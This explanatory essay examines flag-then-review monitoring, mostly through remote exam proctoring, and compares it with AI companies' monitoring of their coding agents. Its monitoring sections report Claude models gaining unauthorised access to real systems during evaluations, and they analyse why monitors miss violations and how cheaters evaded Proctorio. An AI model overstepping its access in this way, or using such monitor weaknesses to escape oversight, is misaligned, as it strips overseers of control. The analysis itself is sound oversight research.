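# Flag-then-review monitoring and what exam proctoring software shows about its failures

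## How flag-then-review monitoring works

Flag-then-review monitoring is a way of supervising more activity than people have time to watch. Software, called the monitor, checks all of the activity or a large sample of it and flags suspicious cases. A person, called the reviewer, then examines the flagged cases, and the reviewer or someone else decides what to do about the ones that look like real violations.

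Universities use pipelines of this kind to supervise exams that students take at home. In remote exam proctoring, software watches the student through the webcam, microphone and screen of the student's own computer. The technology is older than the pandemic. Heinrich (2025), in *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems*, dates computer-based proctoring to the early 2000s, while Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?*, put the first online platforms in 2008. Campus closures in 2020 then made it common. Coghlan and colleagues cite a poll from that year in which 54% of educational institutions used online proctoring, and according to Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Examiners*, another 23% were planning or considering it. Balash and colleagues also counted user reviews of eight proctoring extensions for the Chrome browser.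 Only 292 appeared in 2018 and 2019 together, and by the end of 2020 the total stood at 2,348. (Reviews are a crude measure of use, since angry users probably write more of them, and the average rating had by then sunk almost to the lowest possible.)

AI companies have since built similar pipelines to monitor their own AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work by running commands and editing files. One AI model reads transcripts of another's actions and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies known to have published anything about this monitoring.

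### One exam session, from recording to consequence

Suppose a student sits a sixty-minute exam at home and the university uses Proctorio, a widely used proctoring system. Before the exam, the student may have to hold a photo ID up to the camera and show the room. The instructor has already chosen what the software will record. Proctorio's (2021) guide for exam administrators lists webcam video, sound, screen contents and the websites the student visits.

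While the student works, the software marks each moment at which it detects a behaviour on its list, such as a second face in the picture or a move away from the exam page. After the student submits, it combines these detections into a suspicion score for the whole session. In its instructions for staff, Texas State University describes the score as a quick calculation that aggregates the frames counted as suspicious under the instructor's settings.

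The instructor then sees the class as a list, with the highest scores in red at the top and the lowest in green at the bottom. Each school decides how far down the list to review. Eindhoven University of Technology, for example, recommends that reviewers always look at the top 20% of suspicion levels. This rule sends a fifth of the class to review regardless of how many students cheated, whereas a fixed score cut-off could send nobody or everybody.

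Clicking on a name opens a timeline of the session with the suspicious frames in yellow and red, so the reviewer can jump from one to the next without watching the full hour. How closely the reviewer looks can depend on the score. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, describes a cheating experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Staff watched the whole recording if the score was above 30, clicked through the peaks the software had indicated if it was between 21 and 30, and made only a spot check if it was 20 or below.

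The reviewer then has to judge whether the student broke a rule. The software may have flagged a student for looking away from the screen forty times, and the reviewer has to work out whether the student was reading notes or staring at a wall. Proctorio makes the exam administrators solely responsible for that judgment. The review may lead to no action, a conversation with the student, or a formal misconduct case that ends in a lost grade.

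"Flag" can refer to a single moment or a whole session. Proctorio marks individual moments, but a school that sets a cut-off flags whole sessions, and a session can contain several marked moments and still score low. Error rates are unclear unless readers know which of the two they count. The rates defined below count sessions.

### What goes into a suspicion score

Bergmans and colleagues describe most fully how Proctorio calculates its number. Part of it comes from metrics, which are things the software observes during one student's session: leaving the exam page, copying and pasting, resizing the browser, sound levels, head and eye movement, extra faces, and leaving the room. Each metric has a weight. In the default profile that the Twente team used, all of these had a weight of 1, while keystrokes had a weight of 0, so typing patterns did not count.

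The rest comes from abnormalities, which measure how far the student differs from the group average. An instructor can switch each one on or off but cannot weight it. The default profile counted unusual start times, end times and exam durations, along with signs of collusion, and ignored unusual typing, mouse movement and sound.

The weighted metrics and the number of abnormalities together determine a score from 0 to 100, but Bergmans and colleagues do not give the formula. By default, a score of up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high.

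A score of 60 reflects weights that somebody chose, not a 60% chance that the student cheated. Nothing in the method that Bergmans and colleagues describe ties the score to how often students who receive it turn out to have cheated. The score also depends partly on classmates, since the same behaviour may count as abnormal in one class but not in another where everyone does it. Oregon State Ecampus advises its instructors that comparing a student's surroundings with those of classmates may be useful in large courses but may not help in small ones.

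Customers can change nearly all of this, even after the exam is over. Taft College's *Reviewing Exams with Proctorio* (2020) explains that moving from the lenient to the moderate setting after a test will raise students' suspicion levels. Oregon State Ecampus suggests lowering the weight on sound and recalculating if the software keeps flagging background noise in students' homes. The effect on scores can be large. One Twente session scored 36 under the default profile, at the very bottom of the medium band. The same recording scored 62, which is high, under a profile that tripled the weight on sound and counted unusual sound levels as an abnormality.

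It is unclear what the default settings are. Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* states that the suspicion level is zero by default, so nobody gets flagged until an administrator changes something. But the default profile at Twente produced scores between 12 and 51. Perhaps the defaults differ between versions or institutions. In any case, a score means little to someone who does not know the settings behind it.

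### Who watches, and when

The services that companies sell as proctoring differ mainly in what the human does. In live proctoring, a person watches the video feed during the exam and can step in. The University of Toronto's *ProctorU* page describes a live service in which a professional proctor watches the whole test and can intervene if the student tries to contact someone or use forbidden material. ProctorU also sells a version in which a professional proctor reviews the recording after the exam.

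With automated flagging, the company supplies only the recording and the flags, and an instructor or someone else at the school reviews them, as in the Proctorio example above. This arrangement is presumably the cheapest to buy, because the school provides the labour.

The categories overlap in practice. Coghlan and colleagues note that a person can look at the software's red flags during the exam as well as afterwards, so a live proctor may also work from flags. Most of the systems Heinrich examined offer both live and recorded modes.

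In May 2021 ProctorU stopped selling the automated-only version. Its chief executive argued that humans are best able to determine whether behaviour is suspicious or breaks the rules. The company sells human proctoring, so it had a commercial interest in saying so. But ProctorU (2021) also quoted best-practice standards from two testing associations, which say that recording with later review falls short of proctoring and is unsuitable for high-security exams. The associations allow that it may still be better than no supervision, provided that somebody reviews all the videos and that the reviewers have detailed information on what to look for. A company with trained staff can write those conditions into a contract, but a lecturer with 150 students and no training in reviewing the videos may well meet neither.

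### One AI agent's transcript

For example, an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, might ask the coding agent Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent opens files, edits them and runs commands. The log of these actions, called a transcript, serves the same purpose as the recording of an exam.

Anthropic described the later stages in its Risk Report of February 2026. A monitor, which was itself a Claude model, ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Each time it ran, it analysed the agent's earlier actions in the transcript as well as the latest one, so it covered more than 10% of everything the agents did. It produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. (Anthropic reports positives here and not scores, though a yes-or-no answer also needs a line drawn somewhere.)

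No human looked at most of these. A second Claude model filtered out the common kinds of false positive, and a summarising tool condensed the remaining transcripts. A researcher in AI control, the field concerned with keeping AI systems safe even if they try to misbehave, then read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. That number had grown to about 50 a week by August, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

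Anthropic's pipeline has more automated steps between the recording and the reviewer than a typical exam pipeline does. The instructor sees a ranked list of every student and could in principle open any student's recording, whereas the Anthropic researcher sees only what the filter and the summariser let through. GovAI points out that later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged.

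If the researcher thinks a transcript shows something bad, staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Anthropic says it is more likely to set up a well-staffed effort for major problems, and less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. An investigation may also change how the company trains later models. As of that February report, neither the monitor nor employees had found any action in real use that would significantly contribute to the kinds of sabotage the company was looking for.

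### Reviewing an action or blocking it

Apart from live proctoring, everything described so far is what GovAI calls offline monitoring. The agent has already run the command by the time anyone examines it, just as the student has already handed in the exam.

The alternative is to stop the action before it happens. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one response, a classifier meant to detect attempts to break out of a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Unlike in flag-then-review monitoring, the software acts on the flag before a person sees it. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal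 use of its frontier agents, so it uses both approaches.

Exam software can also block actions. Proctorio can disable new tabs, the clipboard, printing and second monitors for every student in the exam, whether or not anyone is under suspicion. Some other systems act on what they detect. Heinrich distinguishes automated alerts, such as a prompt to adjust the camera, from automated decisions, such as ending the exam, which affect the student's result without a check by a human proctor.

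The choice between reviewing and blocking depends mostly on the harm a mistake would do. A false flag takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, at least if the reviewer recognises it as false, so a designer can flag quite freely. A false block immediately interrupts an honest student's exam or an agent's legitimate work. But late review works best when someone can still undo the damage. A university can cancel a grade weeks later, but it may be impossible to reverse what an agent did to somebody else's computers.

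### Why people build pipelines this way

Exam proctoring uses automated flagging mainly because of the volume of video. A sixty-minute exam for 150 students produces 150 hours of it. Flagging was supposed to save instructors time by directing them to the key points in a recording, eCampus News (2021) reported. ProctorU estimated that reviewing the recordings of such an exam can take nine hours, which is more than a working day even at less than four minutes per student.

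AI companies have far more material to review. While investigating the incidents of 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first scan flagged 9.2 million. One person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work to read those at one minute each. Anthropic had Claude do the second-stage review.

The other reason is responsibility. Proctoring companies generally insist that their software does not decide who cheated. Proctorio says its product follows rules set by an administrator and makes no judgments of its own. ProctorU said much the same about its automated service, where only the school or test provider could find misconduct. This seems right about the last stage but less convincing about the earlier ones, because the company chooses which behaviours the software can detect and how it combines them, and the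 resulting ranking determines whose recording someone opens first.

Not all proctoring systems leave decisions to people. Of the 33 systems in Heinrich's review, 24 had descriptions detailed enough to analyse, and 21 of those set flags automatically. Ten clearly left alerts and decisions to people. Three had some form of automated decision-making, and one of them, HirePro, advertised that customers could "eliminate manual reviews". Most of the descriptions did not state clearly how much the software may do by itself.

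### Counting the errors

A monitor can err by missing a real violation or by flagging someone innocent. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 exam sessions, 50 students cheat. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real violations, is therefore 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No violation | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

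Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

People often confuse the last two. In this example, seven in ten flags are wrong, although a false positive rate of 10% sounds as if only one in ten would be. A vendor who advertises the 10% and an instructor who complains that most flags are false could both be describing this table accurately.

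Outside an experiment, the school knows only the bottom row of the table, 135 flagged sessions and 865 others. Reviewers can estimate precision if they examine all 135 carefully, but they have no reason to open the other 865, which include the sessions of the ten missed cheaters.

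## Why most flags are false

In the hypothetical exam with 1,000 sessions, about 70% of the flags were false, mainly because honest students far outnumbered cheaters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Before any flag, the odds that a student is cheating are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, so a cheating session is eight times as likely as an honest one to set off a flag. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 8 to 19, which means 8 out of every 27 flagged sessions, or about 30%, involve cheating. Counting the flags directly gives the same percentage.

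Most flags are correct only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the number of innocent cases per violation. When 5% of students cheat, there are 19 innocent students for each cheater, so most flags from a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 8 are false.

Precision can therefore be low because the signal is weak, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, or because violations are very rare. A school with weak signals can look for better ones or stop counting the worst, but if violations are rare enough, even an excellent monitor will produce mostly false flags.

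### Weak signals

A signal is weak if honest people produce it nearly as often as cheaters do. If dogs bark in 3% of honest sessions and 3% of dishonest ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a flag for barking doesn't change the odds of cheating. Looking away from the screen is somewhat better evidence, since a student who reads notes has to look at them, but many people also look away to think. If a long glance occurs in 90% of cheating sessions and 60% of honest ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. An odd window size is also weak evidence, because a student may resize the browser to read small print.

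Recordings of real exams contain a lot of ordinary movement and noise. For *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) watched recordings of 298 University of Louisville students taking exams under the proctoring software Respondus Monitor. More than 10% of the students had some background noise. Many leaned their heads on their hands, wiped their faces, or moved so close to the camera that their mouths were out of the picture, and some left the picture altogether. ProctorU's chief executive wrote in Times Higher Education that instructors end up reviewing similar things, such as sneezes, spilled water bottles and noisy roommates. He argued that software can detect someone blowing their nose but can't distinguish an allergy from an attempt to cheat.

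The Louisville data also allow a very rough estimate of a likelihood ratio. Respondus Monitor assigns each session a low, medium or high priority for review. It gave a medium or high priority to 4 of the 12 recordings (33%) in which the researchers saw possible cheating, and to 61 of the other 346 students in its output (18%), so the likelihood ratio was a little under 2. The estimate rests on four people, and the researchers could only count cheating that was visible on camera. When they were unsure, they recorded no cheating. Still, the estimate is about what one would expect from a system that relies on faces and noises.

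*The Accuracy of AI-Based Automatic Proctoring in Online Exams* (Tweissi, Al Etaiwi and Al Eisawi, 2022) compared another automated system with five human proctors at a university in the Middle East. The system was wrong on 74 of 244 exam attempts (30%), assuming the human proctors were right. Its average violation score was also higher than theirs (36% against 26%), which suggests that it erred mostly by over-flagging. The count of 74 combines false flags with misses, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

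Some signals are stronger. Duolingo, which runs an online English test, analyses keystroke rhythm to detect copy-typing, which means transcribing text from another source instead of composing it. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) puts this signal's false positive rate at about 1%. Assuming for illustration that the signal catches half of copy-typists, its likelihood ratio is 50. If 5% of test takers were copy-typing, 72% of flags would then be correct.

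### The California bar exam

The most detailed public record of what happens to proctoring flags comes from California, which held its first remote bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, in October 2020 using software from ExamSoft. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) reports that an AI tool checked each recording for anomalies after the exam, and a human proctor reviewed it separately. The State Bar then did its own review, sent notices to the people it still suspected, and examined their recordings again before upholding or dismissing each case.

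ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* gives the numbers as of 8 January 2021:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Share of all remote examinees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam remotely | 8,920 | | 100% |
| Flagged | 3,190 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Received a notice | 432 | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Violation upheld | 47 | 10.9% | 0.5% |

Only 1.5% of the flags had led to an upheld violation. If the State Bar upheld all six pending cases, the share would rise to 1.7%.

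The reported totals differ slightly, but not enough to affect the argument. Some reports divide the flags by 9,301 examinees, which gives 34% instead of 36%. According to the State Bar of California, 9,301 people took the exam but only 8,920 took it online, so 8,920 is the right denominator. The count of 432 notices is also uncertain. ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* reports that the State Bar had not upheld 376 of them, and adding the 47 upheld and 6 pending cases gives 429, the number that Bloomberg Tax later used.

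The 1.5% is the share of flagged examinees whose violations the State Bar upheld, which is not the same as the share who cheated (the precision of the flags). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, roughly equated the two when it treated the State Bar's clearing of 98% of flagged examinees as evidence that nearly all the flags were false. According to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021), the 47 upheld cases included people who had left the camera's view or had food or drink in the room. Some of them had probably gained no advantage. The State Bar also required strong evidence, so it may have cleared some people who did cheat.

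Many flags also picked up real events that were not cheating. In Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020), a State Bar spokeswoman pointed out that some applicants had food, drinks or digital clocks with them, which a proctor at an in-person exam would typically have stopped at the door. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* describes an examinee whose laptop crashed during the first essay question. He spent almost three hours on the phone trying to get help, and later received a notice for using an electronic device during the exam.

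One can calculate an upper limit on the precision without knowing who cheated. If 5% of the remote examinees cheated, there were 446 cheaters. Even if the software flagged all of them, they would make up only 14% of the 3,190 people flagged. In general, precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of cases flagged, so if a system flags 36% of people, most of its flags will be false unless at least 18% of people are cheating.

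The software presumably did not catch everyone. If, for example, 5% cheated, the sensitivity was 50% and the false positive rate was 35%, the software would have flagged 223 cheaters and 2,966 honest people. That total of 3,189 (about 36%) is almost exactly the real number. The precision would be 7%. A flag would have a likelihood ratio of 1.4, raising the probability that someone cheated from 5% to 7%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 4%, so the State Bar would have learned very little about any individual either way.

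Nobody measured these rates, and other combinations fit the flag count equally well. If 20% of examinees cheated, a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 32% would also produce about 3,190 flags, and 28% of them would be correct.

A long exam can produce a false positive rate of 35% even if the monitor rarely flags an honest person in any given hour. The California exam lasted 9.5 hours over two days, and examinees had to keep their eyes within view of the camera throughout each section. If an honest person has a 4.6% chance of setting off a flag in each hour, independently of the other hours, the chance of at least one flag over the whole exam is 1 − 0.954^9.5, or about 36%.

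The State Bar's director of admissions said that more than 3,000 flags was not alarming given the volume of applicants. This does not seem like a good explanation, since volume affects the number of flags but not the share of people who get one. (Other states that used ExamSoft's software for the same exam sent far fewer notices.)

### Who gets the false flags

A single false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. The main purpose of the Louisville study was to look for such differences. Yoder-Himes and colleagues took the Respondus Monitor reports for one exam in each of four large science courses in autumn 2020, 357 students in all. They classified each student's skin tone from the photo taken at the start of the exam, and compared what the software had reported for each group. These are the averages:

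| | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187 students) | Lighter skin (129 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of exam spent flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The likely mechanism is face detection. The software reports a student as missing when it fails to find a face in the picture, and it failed more often with darker faces. Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to receive a medium or high priority for review.

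Men and women received similar numbers of flags, although the software detected men's faces slightly less well. But women with darker skin got 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin, while most comparisons for men with darker skin were not statistically significant. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that darker-skinned women face the greatest bias. This is plausible, but the sample included only 24 women and 17 men with darker skin, and a group of 17 can easily be too small to show a real difference.

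The researchers checked whether the students' behaviour explained the gap, using the 298 recordings that were still available. They found no significant differences between the groups in possible cheating, noise or movement, and none of the 12 possible cheaters was Black. Lighting is a better candidate explanation, since students with darker and medium skin more often had the light behind them or to one side. But the difference was small, and across the whole sample the position of the light did not correlate with flags. The study covers one version of one product at one university. The researchers also did not look at whether instructors accused anyone because of the flags, so it is unknown whether the unequal flagging led to unequal punishment.

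*Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) tested the face recognition in Examplify, ExamSoft's exam program. Examplify can compare a student's face with a reference photo before the exam and at intervals during it, using a publicly available package called face-api.js. Burgess and colleagues ran the package on four large collections of photos and found that, on average, it judged two pictures of the same person to show different people 11.5% of the time. In an exam, each such error could keep an honest student out or send the recording to a reviewer.

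The results vary widely around the average. On the MORPH-II collection, the package wrongly rejected the right person 0.66% of the time and correctly rejected a different person 79% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 120. On the VGGFace2 collection, the figures were 14% and 99.6%, a ratio of about 7. Lighting and head angle greatly affect the results, and both will change while a student sits at home for hours. If one examinee in 1,000 is an impostor, a mismatch with a likelihood ratio of 7 means a 0.7% chance that the wrong person is taking the exam.

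The racial differences also depended on the collection. On VGGFace2, face-api.js wrongly rejected Black people 20% of the time and white people 13% of the time. On LFWA+, the gap was only one percentage point (23% against 22%), and on MORPH-II white people had the higher error rate, though both rates were around 1% or less. Burgess and colleagues therefore show that the errors can be unequal and hard to predict, but not that the same group always has the higher error rate.

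Unequal error rates also change how strong the evidence from a flag is. If the package rejects impostors equally well whatever their race, then on the VGGFace2 numbers a mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 7.7 for a white student and 5 for a Black student. The same flag is therefore weaker evidence against the Black student, but a reviewer who gives all flags the same weight will ignore this difference.

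ExamSoft's chief executive told US senators that the company had investigated claims of systemic glitches related to race or gender and found none. He also argued that human review removes the bias, because the reviewer does not know what the AI tool reported. A lawyer for several California examinees told Bloomberg Tax about a Hispanic client whom the face recognition software had marked "not present" during exams he completed. The State Bar later exonerated him.

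Other kinds of cheating detection have also made more errors for some groups than for others. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a 2023 test of seven programs that try to recognise AI-written text. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61% of essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English proficiency test, but classified essays by American eighth graders almost perfectly.

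### Rare violations

Axelsson (2000) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that even an excellent signal may not help much if the thing to be detected is rare enough. He introduced the point with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Before the test, the odds that a person is ill are 1 to 9,999. A positive result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 99, which makes them about 1 to 101, so the patient has roughly a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is the base-rate fallacy of the title.

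Axelsson wrote about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches both and raises a false alarm on one event in 100,000 will produce two true alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of about two-thirds. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, which still sounds good, there are about 100 false alarms a day and the precision falls to about 2%.

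Sensitivity matters much less than the false alarm rate. When Axelsson lowered sensitivity from 100% to 70% while keeping the stricter false alarm rate, precision fell only from 66% to 58%. He concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of intrusion detection. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data while intrusions probably would not increase as fast.

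AI monitoring can involve much rarer violations. Suppose an AI company has 10 million transcripts of its agents' work, and 10 of them contain something seriously harmful. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so its likelihood ratio is 900, hundreds of times that of the illustrative exam monitor in California. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful transcripts but also about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct.

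ProctorU's estimate for exam recordings implies a review time of 3.6 minutes each. At that speed, reading 10,009 transcripts would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work, and the reviewer would spend about half an hour of it on the nine real cases. An agent's transcript can be long and technical, so each one would probably take longer. At 15 minutes each, the total is 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The Anthropic researcher who was reading about 50 transcripts a week by August 2026 would need almost four years to read them all.

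Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add one true flag. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would help far more but still leave 1,000 false flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could raise only nine false flags in ten million transcripts, a false positive rate of just under one in a million. Even verifying that rate would be hard, because someone would have to check many millions of harmless transcripts.

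A more realistic approach is to add a second automated filter, as Anthropic does. If the filter forwards 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, it leaves about 8 harmful transcripts and 100 harmless ones, which a person could read in a day at the faster speed. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the filter's likelihood ratio of 90 multiplies the monitor's 900. Multiplying the ratios relies on the strong assumption that the filter performs just as well on transcripts the monitor has already flagged. If one AI model flags a harmless transcript, another may well flag it too, especially if both are versions of the same model, so the real gain from a second filter is likely to be smaller.

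### Is cheating really rare?

Axelsson noted that the base-rate problem he described would largely go away if intrusions made up 30% or more of activity, though a site with that many intrusions would be in serious trouble. Cheating on exams may be nearly that common. If so, proctoring flags may be imprecise because the signals are poor rather than because cheating is rare.

A fair amount of survey evidence suggests that cheating is common. *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams* (Newton and Essex, 2023) combined 19 studies covering 4,672 students, of whom 44.7% admitted to cheating in an online exam. The share was 29.9% in samples from before the pandemic and 54.7% in samples from during it. These may well be underestimates, because students have good reasons not to confess. Nearly all the samples also consisted of volunteers, and the kinds of people who tend to cheat are less likely to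 answer surveys.

These are shares of students who had ever cheated, however, and a base rate for flags needs the share of exam sessions that involve cheating. The two can be very different. If each student had taken ten online exams and each admitted cheater had cheated once, only 4.5% of the sessions would involve cheating. If the cheaters cheated every time, it would be 44.7%. A UK survey of 900 undergraduates narrows the period to one academic year. One in six admitted to cheating in online exams during that year, according to Times Higher Education's *One in six UK students admits cheating in online exams* (2022). With eight exams a year, this would imply a rate per exam of between 2% and 17%. (A legal service that helps students contest university decisions commissioned the survey.)

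Newton and Essex also describe an experiment that measured cheating in a single exam. The researchers set up a decoy website with the questions from an open online course's exam and a button to reveal the answers, and recorded which test takers clicked it. From these clicks and an analysis of copied text, they estimated that about 30% had cheated.

Proctored exams probably have lower rates of cheating. In one study that Newton and Essex review, 39.8% of students in unproctored exams admitted to searching the web during the exam, compared with 8.5% in proctored ones. But most of this research predates widely available AI assistants. In spring 2026, an economics professor at Brown University concluded that at least 50 of his 86 students had used AI on a take-home midterm. Among the 59 students who finished the course, the average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on a proctored final. Topaz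 and Bahl found that the two sets of scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06), as one would expect if much of the midterm work was not the students' own. But a final that tested quite different skills could have had the same effect, so this case does not give a reliable cheating rate.

A rate of 2% to 15% per proctored exam seems plausible, but this is very uncertain. The table shows the precision for different base rates and likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is 1.4 in the California illustration, 8 in the 1,000-session example, 50 in the keystroke example and 900 for the AI monitor.

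| Base rate | Ratio 1.4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 34% | 90% |
| 5% | 7% | 30% | 72% | 98% |
| 30% | 38% | 77% | 96% | 99.7% |

For exams, the objection is mostly right. At a base rate of 5%, a signal as strong as the keystroke example would make most flags correct, but a signal with a ratio of 1.4 would leave 93% of them false. A weak signal helps little even when cheating is common. If 30% of students cheat, 38% of the weak monitor's flags are correct, but a reviewer who picked sessions at random would find cheating in 30% of them.

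In the top row, violations are so rare that even the strongest monitor's flags are almost always false. Whether AI monitoring belongs in this row depends on what the company counts as a violation. Attempts at serious sabotage may be that rare or rarer. Lesser misbehaviour, such as ignoring an instruction, could easily occur in 1% of transcripts, and at that rate nine in ten of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

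If 30% of California's bar examinees cheated, in line with the high survey figures, then even random flagging would have picked out about 957 cheaters, but the State Bar upheld only 47 cases. Most of the flags it dismissed might still have been false, but its reviewers would also have cleared more than 900 people who had cheated. Bar examinees may have cheated much less than the students in the surveys, since getting caught can keep them from becoming lawyers. But Burgess and colleagues point out that debt and pressure also give some candidates a strong motive to cheat, and we can't tell from the numbers of flagged and upheld cases which effect was larger.

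## Missed cheating and evasion

The State Bar of California could count its flags and upheld violations, but it couldn't tell how many people cheated among the 5,730 remote examinees whom the software never flagged. In the hypothetical exam with 1,000 sessions, suppose reviewers correctly find that 40 of the 135 flagged students cheated. The software flagged 80% of the cheaters if 50 students cheated in total, but only 10% if 400 did. The school's records would be the same in both cases. An AI company that reads only the transcripts its monitor flagged likewise can't tell how much misconduct the monitor missed.

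Reviewing a random sample of unflagged recordings would help find missed cheating, but only if reviewers can recognise it. If the software missed cheating because nothing unusual appeared on the recording, a reviewer will probably miss it too. Anonymous surveys can suggest how many students cheat, but nobody can match an anonymous admission to a recording.

To measure sensitivity, researchers must already know who cheated. Bergmans and colleagues ensured this at the University of Twente by recruiting students and telling some of them to cheat. The only earlier research of this kind they had found was two trials of other exam software at their own university, in 2016 and 2017. The conclusion from those trials was that students could get around both products in many ways.

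### The Twente experiment

The university had decided early in the pandemic not to rely on online proctoring, and its computer science students were overwhelmingly against it. The researchers invited all 720 computer science bachelor's students to try Proctorio, accepted all 30 who volunteered, and paid them the teaching assistant rate. The test imitated one from a first-year course they had all taken, and the results did not count. The exam program ran on its strictest setting, which kept the test full-screen and allowed no other tabs or applications.

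The researchers asked six students to cheat without being detected. Some had volunteered, and the researchers picked the others at random. The six knew who the other cheaters were and could discuss their plans. They chose their own methods, but the researchers asked them to concentrate on technical ones. The researchers asked another five students to take the test honestly but act nervously, by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual. The remaining 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, one reviewer per student. They could see Proctorio's results but did not know the students' roles.

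| Role | Students | Range of suspicion scores | Flagged by Proctorio | Suspected by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to cheat | 6 | 13–48 | 0 | 1 |
| Told to act nervously | 5 | 21–49 | 0 | 1 |
| Behaving normally | 19 | 12–51 | 0 | 0 |

The scores come from Proctorio's default settings. For students who had to restart the test, the table uses their highest score. "Flagged" here means a high suspicion level (60 or more), which nobody reached. The student with the highest score was behaving normally.

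The cheaters scored slightly higher as a group. A randomly chosen cheater has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest student about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. A score unrelated to cheating would give 50%. With only six cheaters, a difference this small could easily be chance.

Proctorio had locked out the cheater whom a reviewer caught several times, and that student made six attempts at the test. The honest student whom a reviewer suspected was one of the five acting nervously, and had also restarted the test. Perhaps the restarts made both students look suspicious.

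### How close to zero?

Bergmans and colleagues concluded that Proctorio's sensitivity should be put "at very close to zero". The software flagged none of the six cheaters in their experiment, but a sample that small is also consistent with a higher sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is s, the chance of missing all six is (1 − s)^6. That chance is 53% at a sensitivity of 10% and 26% at a sensitivity of 20%. It falls to 5% at a sensitivity of about 39%, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit. The experiment is strong evidence against a sensitivity of 80%, but it can't distinguish a monitor that never works from one that flags a fifth of cheaters. A team would need to see 59 cheaters in a row go unflagged to put the sensitivity below 5% with the same confidence.

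The 39% upper limit is probably too low, because the calculation treats the six cheaters as independent trials. They had talked to each other beforehand. At least four of them took much the same approach, according to *Interview with an Essay Mill Founder*, an issue of The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter whose author defends proctoring. If the six amounted to only three independent trials, the upper limit would be 63%.

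The estimate also depends on what counts as a flag. If the university had reviewed the students with the top 20% of suspicion levels, as Eindhoven recommends, it would have reviewed one of the six cheaters, a sensitivity of 17%. A random fifth of the students would have included about as many cheaters, 1.2 on average.

The Cheat Sheet criticizes press reports for leaving out a result in Proctorio's favour: it flagged none of the 24 honest students, including the nervous ones. This is true but not very reassuring. Proctorio flagged nobody at all, so the result doesn't show that it can tell honest students from cheaters. Zero false flags out of 24 is also compatible with a false positive rate of up to 12%.

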